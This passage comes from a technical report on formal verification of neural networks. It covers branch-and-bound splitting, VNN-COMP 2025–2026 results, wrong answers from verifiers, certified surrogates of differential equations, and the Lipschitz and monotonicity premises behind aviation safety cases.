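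A certified accuracy of 35% means that 35% of the test images have a proved box around them. It gives no guarantee for images outside those boxes, so it is different from a certified operating range. The 2025 monograph calls such properties local, because each applies to the neighbourhood of one sample input. It explains that global properties, which do not depend on any sample input, give stronger guarantees but are hard to state for images, since a single pixel has no clear meaning. Airspeed and altitude do have clear meanings, so an engineer can write a requirement for a whole range of values. The box for that range is far wider than a few steps of pixel brightness, although it usually has far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels.

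## Splitting the input range until every part is decided

A bound that is too loose on a wide box is often tight enough on each half of it. *Branch and bound* exploits this. The verifier bounds the output on the whole box. If the bound doesn't settle the requirement, the verifier cuts the box in two, bounds each half, and keeps cutting whatever remains undecided. Every part ends in one of three states:

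- *proved*, if the bound meets the requirement for every input in the part
- *violated*, if the verifier has found a concrete input in the part that breaks the requirement
- *undecided*, if the time limit arrives first

A proof for the whole range needs a proof for every part, whereas a single violating input refutes the requirement.

Most verifiers search separately for inputs that violate the safety property. They run the network at promising inputs and change those inputs step by step to make the outputs worse. They usually do this before any splitting, to avoid wasting time trying to prove a false property.

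### The two-ReLU network, box by box

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) has outputs between 0 and 0.5 for x from 0 to 1, but plain intervals gave a lower bound of −1. Suppose safety requires f(x) ≥ −0.1.

On the left half, from 0 to 0.5, the second ReLU is always off and intervals are exact. On the right half, take a box from a to a + w. The first term is at least a and the second is at most 2(a + w) − 1, so the interval lower bound is

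a − (2(a + w) − 1) = 1 − a − 2w.

The true minimum on this box is 1 − a − w, so the bound is too low by w, the width of the box. The last box ends at 1, so a = 1 − w and its lower bound is −w. If all boxes have the same width, w can be at most 0.1, and the right half needs five boxes.

Branch and bound makes small boxes only where it needs them. Halving gives the following sequence.

| Box | Interval lower bound | Result for f ≥ −0.1 |
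|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −1 | split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 | split |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 | proved |
| 0.75 to 1 | −0.25 | split |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | 0 | proved |
| 0.875 to 1 | −0.125 | split |
| 0.875 to 0.9375 | 0 | proved |
| 0.9375 to 1 | −0.0625 | proved |

The right half now takes four boxes. The saving is small here, but it grows quickly with the number of inputs.

The stricter requirement f(x) ≥ 0 is also true, but halving never proves it, because the last box always has a lower bound of −w, which is below 0 however small w becomes. After ten halvings, a box 1/1024 wide is still undecided. A search for violations can't settle the question either, because there are none to find. The linear relaxation proved f(x) ≥ 0 on the whole range in one step.

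The interval error shrinks in proportion to the width of the box, so splitting succeeds once the boxes are small enough for the error to fit inside the margin. If the margin is halved, the boxes must be half as wide where the margin is smallest, and if the margin is zero, splitting may never succeed. Modern verifiers therefore split the input range and use linear bounds on each part.

### Which input to cut

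With several inputs, the verifier must also choose where to split. In the two-input network, s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and t = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Linear bounds gave s + t ≤ 3, but the true maximum is 2. Suppose the requirement is s + t ≤ 2.5.

Cutting x₂ at 0 lowers the bound to 8/3 in both halves, which leaves both undecided. Cutting x₁ at 0 gives a bound of 8/3 where x₁ is positive but 4/3 where it is negative, so the negative half is decided. Repeated poor choices can double the number of boxes at every step without deciding any of them.

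The simplest rule is to cut the widest input, but a wide input may hardly affect the output. In *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, Durand (2025) developed ReCIPH, a rule that chooses the input using information from the bound computation. ReCIPH is part of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research organisation CEA. In one of Durand's small examples, a single cut narrows the computed output range from [0, 22] to [2, 20].

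### Splitting on the state of a ReLU

A verifier can also split on whether a particular ReLU is on or off. In the two-ReLU network, f(x) is x when the second unit is off (2x − 1 ≤ 0) and 1 − x when it is on, so the verifier no longer needs an approximation in either case.

Each case must keep the condition that defines it. Suppose the requirement is f(x) ≤ 0.5. If the verifier forgot the condition in the off case, x could be anything up to 1, and the upper bound would be 1. But 1 − 2x is never negative in this case, so adding a multiple of it cannot make the right-hand side too small:

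f(x) ≤ x + β(1 − 2x), for any β ≥ 0.

With β = 1/2, the right-hand side is 1/2 for every x, which proves the requirement. The on case works the same way with 2x − 1. The program can adjust β to tighten the bound, as it does with the slopes α. These multipliers are the β in αβ-CROWN. In this network, the conditions x ≤ 0.5 and x ≥ 0.5 simply divide the input range into smaller boxes. With more inputs, a condition such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 cuts diagonally across the box, so the verifier can't describe the part as a smaller box and needs the multipliers.

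In the two-input network, fixing both ReLUs gives four cases, with upper bounds of 2, 2, 2 and 0 on s + t. The largest of these, 2, is the exact maximum. Fixing only s is not enough, because the bound stays at 3 when s is on.

Splitting on ReLU states must end, which is a clear advantage over splitting on inputs. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is a single linear function on a region with linear edges, and a linear programme finds its exact minimum. That makes the method complete, apart from rounding errors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of PyRAT as complete for ReLU networks "given enough time". The qualification matters because a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about 10⁹⁰.

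Most on/off patterns of the ReLUs never occur on a small box, because the bounds on most ReLU inputs exclude 0. These units are *stable*, meaning always on or always off, and only the others need splitting. The amount of computation, like the tightness of the bounds, therefore depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute. For example, a unit that is always on and outputs y can be rewritten as c + ReLU(y − c) − ReLU(c − y). This leaves the value unchanged, but if y can be above or below c, the network now has two undecided ReLUs where it had none. The competition benchmark Relusplitter makes networks harder to verify by destabilising stable units without changing the computed function.

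PyRAT splits input ranges for smaller networks and problems, and ReLU states for larger ReLU networks. Input splitting suits a controller with five inputs and 300 ReLUs because there are only five ranges to split. For an image with thousands of pixels, splitting one pixel's range barely changes the bound, but fixing an influential ReLU as active or inactive can change it a lot.

### Why the cost can explode

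If each input range needs k pieces, n inputs need kⁿ boxes. Ten pieces per input make 100 boxes for two inputs, 100,000 for five and 10 billion for ten. Doubling the number of pieces per input multiplies the total by 2ⁿ, which is 32 for five inputs. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and cutting each range once produces a 925-digit number of boxes. Uneven splitting and tighter bounds often greatly reduce these totals, but not always.

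The two-ReLU network forms half of the proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. A *3-SAT* problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, such as "p or not q or r". Every known algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time on some lists. The proof turns a list into a network by giving each variable an input between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The unit ReLU(q − p − r) is 1 if the clause above is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of one such unit per clause, so it reaches 1 when every clause holds.

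An input of 0.5 is neither true nor false, so the network also has to detect values between 0 and 1. The function f does this, because it is 0 at 0 and at 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of f over all inputs. The clauses can all be satisfied exactly when some choice of inputs makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such inputs exist would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

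With v variables and c clauses, this network has c + 2v hidden units, so it is hardly larger than the original problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks with the same number of units, built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. αβ-CROWN decided all 100 correctly in both 2025 and 2026. Because the verification problem is NP-hard, no known method is fast on all networks, but some methods may still be fast on many useful ones.

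### Covering a range or certifying neighbourhoods

A *cover* is a set of boxes that together contain the whole input range. Certified neighbourhoods, such as the small boxes around test images, may not form a cover because they can leave gaps between them.

The spike network shows that certifying a neighbourhood around every test point can still miss unsafe inputs. Its output is 1 at all 101 test points, which are 0.01 apart, but negative between 0.503 and 0.507. If each neighbourhood reaches 0.003 to either side of its test point, the output is at least 0, as required, throughout every neighbourhood, so a good verifier certifies all 101. Together they cover 60% of the range, and the unsafe inputs fill the gap between the neighbourhoods of 0.50 and 0.51.

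Extending each neighbourhood to 0.005 on either side would close the gaps, and the verifier would then find the spike. Gaps matter more as inputs are added, because neighbourhoods that cover 60% of the range along each of five inputs cover only about 8% of the five-dimensional box.

### Keeping account of the boxes

A cover is evidence only if someone can check that it is complete. The safest way to build one is to start with the full range and replace a box only by splitting it into two that both include the cut point. Anyone can then check from the record of cuts that nothing is missing. Laying out boxes separately is riskier because rounding can leave gaps. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999, so ten boxes laid out from 0 this way miss x = 1, one of the two inputs where the two-ReLU network's output is lowest.

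Neighbouring boxes should both include their shared edge. If one box covers x < 0.75 and the next covers x > 0.75, the single point x = 0.75 is left out, and a sensor that rounds its readings may return exactly that value often. The program should also store each cut once and use the same number for both boxes, so that rounding cannot leave a gap between them.

The record must list the coordinates of every undecided box. An engineer who knows only that 99.9% of the range is certified can't tell where the other 0.1% lies, and an aircraft might spend most of its approach there. The 0.1% is a share of volume and doesn't account for how often the inputs occur, so it isn't a probability of failure. For each undecided box, the engineer can allow more computing time, use a tighter method, remove the box from the approved range, or have another system take control inside it. When a box contains a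 violation, further splitting can map how far the unsafe region extends.

Verifiers have bugs, so it helps that a second program can use the list of boxes and their bounds to recheck the result without repeating the search.

### What the competitions measured

Developers have compared their verification tools every year since 2020 at the VNN-COMP competition. Each *instance* consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits within one benchmark can total at most six hours. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A correct answer, whether a proof or a violation, earns 10 points, an undecided instance earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the organisers add up each tool's scores across the benchmarks. Developers choose their tool's settings before the final test sets become public, but they know the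 benchmarks beforehand and can tune for them, so results on an unfamiliar network may be worse.

Seven tools finished the 2025 competition, which had 16 benchmarks in its regular track and nine in an extended one. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. αβ-CROWN won, and won again in 2026. In 2025 it decided 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, or 95%, proving the property in 1,493 and finding violations in 1,082. NeuralSAT decided 90% and PyRAT 78%. αβ-CROWN decided all 1,080 sentence-classification instances and 92% of the others.

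In 2026 the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances, and αβ-CROWN decided 94% of the instances. Vibecheck, a new tool, came second with 92%. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In both years the best tools combined linear bounds with branch and bound and ran on graphics processors.

SuperSimple, a deliberately plain entry in 2026, shows how much splitting contributes because it never splits. It searches for violations and then tries linear bounds, including ones with optimised slopes. The table gives the share of instances decided on six benchmarks.

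| Benchmark | Inputs | Network parameters | αβ-CROWN, 2025 | αβ-CROWN, 2026 | SuperSimple, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 100% | 100% | 49.5% |
| Cersyve, safety certificates for controllers | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| SafeNLP, sentence classification | 30 | 4,000 | 100% | 100% | 76.2% |
| TinyImageNet, photographs in 200 classes | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 87.5% | 88.5% | 17.5% |
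| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 64.5% | 80% | 16.5% |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 0% |

On ACAS Xu, SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 true properties. Agate, another 2026 entry, proved 85 with plain intervals and input splitting. So on a network with five inputs, crude bounds with splitting proved more than good bounds without it. The leading tools, which use both good bounds and splitting, proved all 139. The comparison is less fair for the three image benchmarks, whose designers left out instances that linear bounds alone could prove. For the same reason, the leading tools would decide a larger share of ordinary images than the table shows.

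The number of parameters explains little about how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are among the smaller networks but the hardest in the table. In both years, αβ-CROWN decided all 18 instances on VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. Some of those instances allow only a single pixel to change, so the input box is wide in one direction and flat in the others.

### Wrong answers from sound methods

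A program can be unsound even if the method it implements is sound. The 2025 organisers included 50 false properties, with violations planted where the usual searches rarely find them. αβ-CROWN found violations of all 50. NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA, which uses zonotopes, reported 18 as proved.

Errors were hard to count because the same violating input can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, so a violation close to the limit may disappear when the organisers rerun it. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the 2025 competition twice. When a violation had to reappear exactly, they counted 55 wrong answers for SobolBox, five for NeuralSAT and two for CORA, and the false proofs on the planted benchmark earned points. With a tolerance of one in a million, they counted 437 for SobolBox, 20 for CORA, 19 for NNV, 17 for NeuralSAT and two for PyRAT.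 αβ-CROWN had no wrong answers under either rule.

SobolBox is a special case because it infers its answers from test points. It runs the network at well-spread inputs, searches around the worst ones, and reports a property as true if the outputs it has seen are far enough from violating it. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On sentence classification, 795 of its answers counted as proofs under the strict rule, but only 413 of those counted under the tolerant rule. Its careful search between test points missed hundreds of violations, even though these networks have only 30 inputs and one hidden layer.

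In 2026 the organisers stopped using near-violations to overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues list 955 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for Agate, which its developer attributes to a late bug in the code that wrote out violating inputs. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and αβ-CROWN one, while Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. These counts include only errors that someone could expose. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, compared with 123 for αβ-CROWN. No other tool contradicted ACT, but the benchmark's designers had removed most instances with known violations, so a false proof there would probably go unnoticed.

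Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network, but a reported proof is only as reliable as the tool that produced it, unless it comes with a certificate that another program can check. The organisers hope to require such certificates eventually. Until then, a safety case could include results from two independently written verifiers for every box, although both could still be wrong if they share a false assumption about arithmetic.

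### Controllers with a few sensors, and networks that read images

It is realistic to cover the whole operating range of a controller with about five sensor values. ACAS Xu consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn. When researchers first checked its properties, the runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per property, and in 2026 three tools decided all 186 instances. Engineers have similarly split the inputs of a collision-avoidance table into boxes.

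A decided instance can be a violation, as 47 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances were. Many of the ACAS Xu properties also concern only part of the input range. Cersyve's properties must hold for every state in a bounded range, which is closer to what a regulator would need. αβ-CROWN decided all 12 Cersyve instances, proving six and refuting six. The developer of such a controller can reasonably expect a definite answer if the network is small and the requirement leaves some margin.

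For an image classifier, current tools can certify neighbourhoods around chosen pictures but cannot cover the space of possible pictures. Even the neighbourhoods take a lot of computing time. In one 2026 benchmark, αβ-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 test images, spread over six networks trained to be easy to verify, and left 2,994 undecided. On CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 2/255, it certified 66.0% of the images for the standard network and left 6.6% undecided. For a wider network, it certified 60.3% and left 14.3% undecided. These results do not show which network is more robust, because the wider one would lead by 74.6% to 72.6% if all the undecided images were safe.

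A box that allows every pixel of such an image to change by 8/255 in either direction spans about 6% of each pixel's range. With 3,072 inputs, 10,000 such boxes fill roughly one part in 10³⁶⁹⁰ of the input space. That figure exaggerates the problem, because nearly all pixel combinations are noise that no camera would produce. But nobody has a set of boxes that contains all realistic pictures and little else.

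One way around this is to describe the scene with a few numbers. In a competition benchmark for an aircraft taxiing under camera control, a second network generates the runway picture from four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the controller as a single network with four inputs, and αβ-CROWN decided all 60 instances in both years. The proofs hold for pictures the generator can produce. Whether they apply to a real camera depends on how closely those pictures match what the camera would see.

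## What must be assumed about the correct output between reference points

Suppose a network estimates an aircraft's braking distance and must never underestimate it. A certified lower bound of 1,400 metres on the network's output over a box of inputs proves this for the box only if the true distance is at most 1,400 metres everywhere in it, and a simulation may have supplied the true distance at only a few inputs. Some requirements don't involve unknown values, so this problem doesn't arise. Others need an interpolation assumption, which determines how many reference points the engineer needs and how much error can remain between them.

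### Requirements that need no interpolation

If a controller must never command more than 20 degrees of rudder, a certified upper bound of 18 degrees proves that it never does, so no assumption about the ideal command is needed. An interpolation assumption is also unnecessary when a formula gives the correct output, because a program can bound the formula on a box just as it bounds the network. The remaining difficulty is that verifiers for ReLU networks work with linear functions, and most formulas are nonlinear.

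*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) solved this for networks that approximate known equations of motion. On each box, the method replaces the formula with its tangent at the centre, plus a certified limit on the tangent's error. In one example, the level x of a water tank changes at the rate 1.5 − √x. On the box from 3.5 to 4.5, the tangent at 4 is −0.5 − (x − 4)/4. The second derivative, 1/(4x^1.5), is largest at 3.5, so by Taylor's theorem the formula lies between 0 and 0.0048 above the tangent. Two parallel lines therefore enclose the formula, and an ordinary verifier can check that the network stays within the permitted error of both.

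If the verifier finds an input where this check fails, the program evaluates the formula there to see whether the network really is too far off or the enclosure was too loose. If the enclosure was too loose, the program splits the box. The formula curves much more sharply near an empty tank. On the box from 0.1 to 1.1, the same calculation guarantees only that the tangent's error is at most 0.99, so the boxes there have to be far smaller.

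Mathiesen and colleagues proved that a network with three layers of 64 units has an error of at most 0.007 at every level from 0.1 to 10. The proof took about three seconds. They certified networks of that size for nine systems, each in under 200 seconds. An earlier method, which works with the curved formulas directly, reached its one-hour limit without finishing on seven of the nine.

A further experiment shows why a low average error cannot replace such a proof. A network predicted the next 50 states of a simple system, with a permitted error of 0.1. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, or a typical error of about 0.045, less than half the limit. The verifier still found 1,955 inputs at which the error exceeded 0.1. It also certified 97.20% of the input range, so the developer would know where the network can be trusted.

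### When an equation defines the correct output

Many simulations solve differential equations whose solutions have no known formula. An engineer can still check a network's answer by substituting it into the equation. The *residual* is the resulting difference between the two sides. It depends only on the network and known terms, so a program can bound it without a reference solution.

Developers often train networks to make the residual small at a set of sample points. As Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues (2026) note in *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, this does not certify the solution's value at any particular point. Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026), in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*, instead use interval arithmetic to bound the network's output and its first and second derivatives on boxes.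 They split the boxes with the loosest bounds and sum the results to get certified bounds on the residual over the whole domain.

Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, used a similar approach for neural operators, which are networks that take a whole function as input, such as the forces along a beam, and return another function. They divided a one-dimensional domain into about 34 million cells. For each cell, they computed an interval containing the output at one end and a certified limit on the output's slope. Together, these bound the output everywhere in the cell.

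A small residual does not by itself guarantee a small error. Bounding the error also requires a *stability estimate*, a theorem that limits the error in terms of the residual. Hsiang and colleagues studied, among other equations, −u″ = a for x from 0 to 1, with u equal to 0 at both ends. Subtracting the exact solution from the network's answer gives an error e that satisfies −e″ = residual. If the residual is at most ρ in size and e is 0 at both ends, then |e| is at most ρx(1 − x)/2, which never exceeds ρ/8. Hsiang and colleagues certified a residual of at most 0.1105, which gives an error bound of 0.0138. A small mismatch at the ends raises the bound to 0.0162. This is about five times the actual error of 0.0031, but still informative.

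The Helmholtz equation, −u″ − κ²u = a, describes waves and vibrations, and its stability estimate is much weaker. An error that oscillates at frequency ω leaves a residual ω² − κ² times as large, so if ω² − κ² is 0.01, an error of size 1 leaves a residual of only 0.01. The estimate has to allow for the entire residual coming from such an error. Hsiang and colleagues certified a residual of at most 0.283 and could deduce only that the error was at most 18.03, while the actual error was 0.0007. A better verifier would hardly have helped, because they had already computed the largest residual to within 0.0006.

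Other stability results have their own conditions. The error bounds in *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (2026) require both the exact solution and the network's answer to stay in a region where error growth is limited. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) proves that the network's answers converge to the true solution as the residual vanishes, if those answers belong to a compact set of functions. Roughly, this rules out answers that oscillate faster and faster as training goes on. An engineer who relies on an equation must therefore justify the equation and the conditions of the stability estimate, but needs no assumption about how the solution behaves between reference points.

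Sampling the input can still introduce an interpolation assumption. In an example from Hsiang and colleagues, a network receives sin(2πx) sampled at eight evenly spaced points. Adding 0.1·(1 − cos(16πx)) changes none of the eight samples, but it raises the input by as much as 0.2 between them and raises the operator's output by 0.1 everywhere. A verifier that works only with the samples reports no change in the output, because the samples are the same.

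### A limit on how fast the correct output can change

Suppose now that a slow simulation gives the correct output g only at separate reference points. The engineer may be able to justify a Lipschitz constant L, so that the values of g at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. Take a box that contains a reference point xᵢ, and let r be the distance from xᵢ to the farthest point of the box. For the network f and every x in the box,

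|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − g(xᵢ)| + |g(xᵢ) − g(x)| ≤ max over the box of |f − g(xᵢ)| + L·r.

The first step inserts g(xᵢ) and applies the triangle inequality. In the final expression, g(xᵢ) is a known number, so a verifier can bound the first term with the methods already described. The second term comes entirely from the assumption.

For example, suppose the box runs from 0.45 to 0.55, the reference value at 0.5 is 2, and L is 10. If a verifier proves that the network's output lies between 1.97 and 2.04, the first term is 0.04. The second is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the certified error is 0.54. Even a perfect verifier could not bring this error below 0.5 without more reference points or a smaller L.

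The number of reference points becomes impractical as inputs are added. With L = 10 and a margin of 0.05, r can be at most 0.005, so each reference point can cover a cell 0.01 wide. Covering one input that runs from 0 to 1 takes 100 points, and covering six such inputs takes 10¹². Running a one-second simulation at each of those points would take about 32,000 years on one computer.

Even this is optimistic, because it measures distance by the largest change in any single input. If L refers to ordinary straight-line distance, the corners of a six-dimensional cell are √6 times as far from the centre as its faces are, so the cells must be √6 times narrower and there are 216 times as many. The calculation also uses the whole margin for L·r and leaves nothing for the network's own deviation. If L·r and the deviation each get half the margin, the cells are half as wide and there are 64 times as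 many. Using a smaller local constant where g is nearly flat saves many points, but the engineer has to justify each local constant too.

A program can compute such constants for the network from its weights. Gründler and colleagues, for example, obtain a certified Lipschitz constant on each box from their enclosure of the derivatives. There is usually no comparable way to compute L for the reference function. Estimating it from the steepest slope between any two reference points is unsafe, because no such slope can exceed the true constant, and the estimate is too low unless the points happen to capture the steepest stretch. The 101 test outputs of the spike network would give an estimate of 0, although its slope reaches 500, and multiplying the estimate by a safety factor of ten would still give 0. Reference points can therefore show only that a proposed L is too small, which takes just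 one pair with a steeper slope.

### A known direction of change

A function is *non-decreasing* if raising any of its inputs never lowers its output. For instance, a faster aircraft doesn't stop in a shorter distance if everything else stays the same. If the output falls as an input rises, the engineer can reverse that input's sign.

If the correct output g never decreases when an input increases, two reference values are enough to bound g over a whole box, however many inputs there are. No limit on how fast g changes is needed. Let y be the corner where every input has its lowest value, and y′ the corner where every input has its highest. Then g(y) ≤ g(x) ≤ g(y′) for every x in the box. If a verifier proves that the network's output lies between m and M on the box, the network's error there is at most the larger of M − g(y) and g(y′) − m. To show that the network never underestimates g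 on the box, it is enough to prove that m ≥ g(y′).

Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, found a way to prove this without bound propagation. They cover the input range with boxes and train a network that is itself non-decreasing. In each box, they require the network's output at the lowest corner to be at least the correct value at the highest corner. They call these pairs of an input and a required value *majoring points*. For any x in the box,

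f(x) ≥ f(y) ≥ g(y′) ≥ g(x).

The first inequality holds because the network is non-decreasing and x is at least y in every coordinate. The second is the requirement, and one run of the network is enough to check it. The third holds because the correct output is non-decreasing and x is at most y′ in every coordinate. Since the boxes cover the range, the network overestimates everywhere in it.

Take g(x) = x² for x from 0 to 1, with four equal boxes. The network must output at least 0.0625 at 0, 0.25 at 0.25, 0.5625 at 0.5 and 1 at 0.75. Any non-decreasing network that passes these four checks lies on or above x² throughout. The checks reduce accuracy, because at 0.75 the correct value is 0.5625 and the network's output must be at least 0.4375 too high. With 100 boxes, the largest overestimate the checks require is about 0.02.

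A network is non-decreasing if all its weights are zero or positive and its activation functions never decrease. With ReLU, such weights can produce only curves that bend upwards, so the network could not follow an output that levels off. Gauffriau and colleagues therefore used tanh. They penalised underestimates more heavily than overestimates during training, then checked every majoring point. They also proved that a large enough network can pass all the checks, but the proof doesn't give the size, so a developer may have to enlarge the network and train again. Once the network passes, the finite set of point tests proves a claim about a range, given two premises. The signs of the weights establish one premise, and the developer has to justify the other.

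An even grid becomes as impractical here as under a Lipschitz assumption, so Gauffriau and colleagues also split boxes adaptively, leaving a box whole once the correct output rises little from one corner to the other. In a two-input example, a fine even grid had 22,500 majoring points, while adaptive splitting at two coarser settings had 14,898 and 3,315.

#### The aircraft experiment

Gauffriau and colleagues applied the method to an industrial simulation of an aircraft, with six inputs and an output that is non-decreasing in them. In flight, a system would compare the output with a threshold to decide whether an action is safe. An overestimate makes the aircraft take the action less often, but an underestimate could make it take the action when it is unsafe. They had 150,000 reference points on a grid and tested the networks on 75,000 random inputs.

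| Network | Root-mean-square error | Tested inputs overestimated | Overestimate proved for the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
| Ordinary, trained on values raised by 300 | 302.6 | 100% | No |
| Monotone, majoring points on the grid | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |
| Monotone, adaptive majoring points | 445.7 | Not reported | Yes |

The second and third networks have almost the same test results. The network with the fixed offset passed all 75,000 tests, which supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that it underestimates on less than about 0.004% of the input volume. The tests don't show whether such inputs exist or where they are. The monotone network's error is only 2% larger, and it never underestimates if the simulation really is non-decreasing.

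Both are about 90 times less accurate than the ordinary network, and most of the monotone network's loss comes from the coarse grid. With six inputs, 150,000 points allow only about seven values per input. The correct output rises by 262.7 on average from the lowest corner of a cell to the highest, and the method forces the network to overestimate by at least that rise at the lowest corner. A finer grid would reduce the error, but halving the cell width for all six inputs takes 64 times as many simulation runs. Gauffriau and colleagues considered the results acceptable for the application. The network needs only about 17,000 stored numbers, roughly a tenth of the size of the dataset, which makes it easier to install on an aircraft.

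### Physical reasons for monotonicity, and a check on the network

A developer has to argue for monotonicity input by input. Vidot (2022) does so for an aircraft's braking distance in *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a doctoral thesis written with Airbus. The network has 15 inputs, ten of which describe the state of four brakes. Each brake can be normal, altered, in emergency mode, burst or released, and a system expert ranked these states from best to worst. The braking distance should be longer if at least one brake is in a worse state and none is in a better one.

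This order does not rank every pair of brake sets. Two altered brakes are neither better nor worse than one normal brake and one in emergency mode, because each set has a brake that is worse than its counterpart. Monotonicity therefore does not determine which of the two distances is longer. Any proof that relies on the order can use only the pairs it ranks.

Vidot's network was not monotone by construction, so the thesis describes a way to measure where it breaks the rule. A solver receives two copies of the network with the same inputs, except that the second copy has worse brakes. It searches a box of inputs for a case in which the second copy gives a shorter distance, which would break the rule. If it finds none, the rule holds throughout the box. Otherwise, it looks for a case that obeys the rule, and if it finds one, the program splits the box and repeats the search. The boxes in which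 the rule always fails give a lower limit on the share of violations, and adding the mixed boxes gives an upper limit. In a toy example, the limits narrow from 75% and 100% after two rounds to 81% and 94% after three.

With 225 possible brake states, the analysis starts from 10,800 ranked pairs, and after five rounds the finest division has more than 100 million parts. Vidot argues that a network with violations can still be approved if the developer can show where they occur and another system takes over there. A network that passes this check everywhere can still get every distance wrong. The check establishes the first inequality in the majoring-point proof. The other two inequalities still require reference values and a monotone reference function.

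Physical intuition about whether an output rises or falls with an input can also be wrong. The drag on an aircraft in level flight first falls as its speed increases from the stall and then rises, so the assumption that drag always increases with speed is false at low speeds. An automatic system can break a monotone relationship that would hold for the mechanics alone, for example by braking harder above a certain weight. Gauffriau and colleagues point out that replacing a function's raw inputs with suitable combinations of them may make it monotone.

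### Jumps, thresholds and resonances

If the correct output jumps, it has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the error formula gives no useful bound for any box that contains the jump. When the developer knows where the jump is, as with a switch at a set airspeed, they can split the input range there and use a separate constant on each side. A reference point can then support only the boxes on its own side. If the developer knows only that the jump lies between two reference points, the correct output at any input between them could be the value from either side of the jump.

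A monotone output can jump, as long as the jump goes in the right direction. The majoring point for the box containing the jump already requires the higher value at the box's lowest corner, so the network has to rise before the correct output does. In an example by Gauffriau and colleagues, adaptive splitting concentrated the points around the jumps. The overestimate in the last box before a jump is still at least the height of the jump, but smaller boxes confine it to a narrower strip.

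No ReLU network can reproduce a jump exactly, because its output is continuous. If the correct output jumps by 10, the network's error at some inputs near the jump must be at least 5 or arbitrarily close to it. No ReLU network can therefore meet a requirement that sets an error limit smaller than half the jump everywhere. The developer can instead allow overestimates, exempt a declared strip around the threshold, or keep the switch in ordinary software and use a separate network on each side. If the network chooses between two manoeuvres that are both safe near the threshold, the requirement can allow either one there.

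Resonance creates a narrow but continuous peak. In a simple vibrating structure with 1% of critical damping, the response at resonance is about 50 times the response to a steady load of the same strength. The response exceeds 35 times the steady response only in a band about 2% of the natural frequency wide, so reference points spaced 10% apart can miss it. The response is not monotone across the peak, and its Lipschitz constant is finite but large. An engineer who can justify a minimum damping level can calculate a bound on the slope. If the engineer also has a reliable range for the natural frequency, they may be able to use monotonicity on either side of the peak and a very fine grid around it. Both assumptions need evidence about the structure itself, which smooth results away from the peak cannot replace.

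### Justifying the premise to an assessor

An assessor has to judge whether each premise holds under all declared operating conditions, including degraded ones such as a wet runway or a failed brake. The table lists evidence that could support each premise and findings that would refute it.

| Premise | Possible support | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed limit or known formula states the requirement | A derivation from the system's safety requirements | A permitted condition in which the limit or formula is unsafe |
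| The correct output solves a known equation, and a stability estimate applies | Experiments that validate the equation, and a proof of the estimate | A permitted condition outside the equation's range of validity |
| The correct output has Lipschitz constant L | A physical limit on the rate of change, or an analysis of the simulation's code | Two reference points with a steeper slope between them |
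| The correct output is monotone | A physical argument for each input, and an expert ranking of discrete states | Two reference points in the wrong order |

The last two premises have the advantage that existing data can reveal a mistake in them. A developer can compare all pairs of reference points before using them, and then run further simulations where either premise looks most doubtful. Passing these checks makes a premise more credible but does not prove it.

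When the reference is a program, the premise must hold for the values the program actually returns. Simulations often stop within some tolerance of the solution, so two results can be slightly out of order even though the exact solution is monotone. If every simulated value is within a proved tolerance τ of the exact one, adding τ to each majoring value restores the proof. Conditional statements in the code are harder to handle because they can create jumps that the physics doesn't have.

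### A surrogate and the system it represents

A surrogate's certified bounds apply to the physical system only if the developer also has a limit on the difference between the surrogate and the system, and widens the bounds by that limit.

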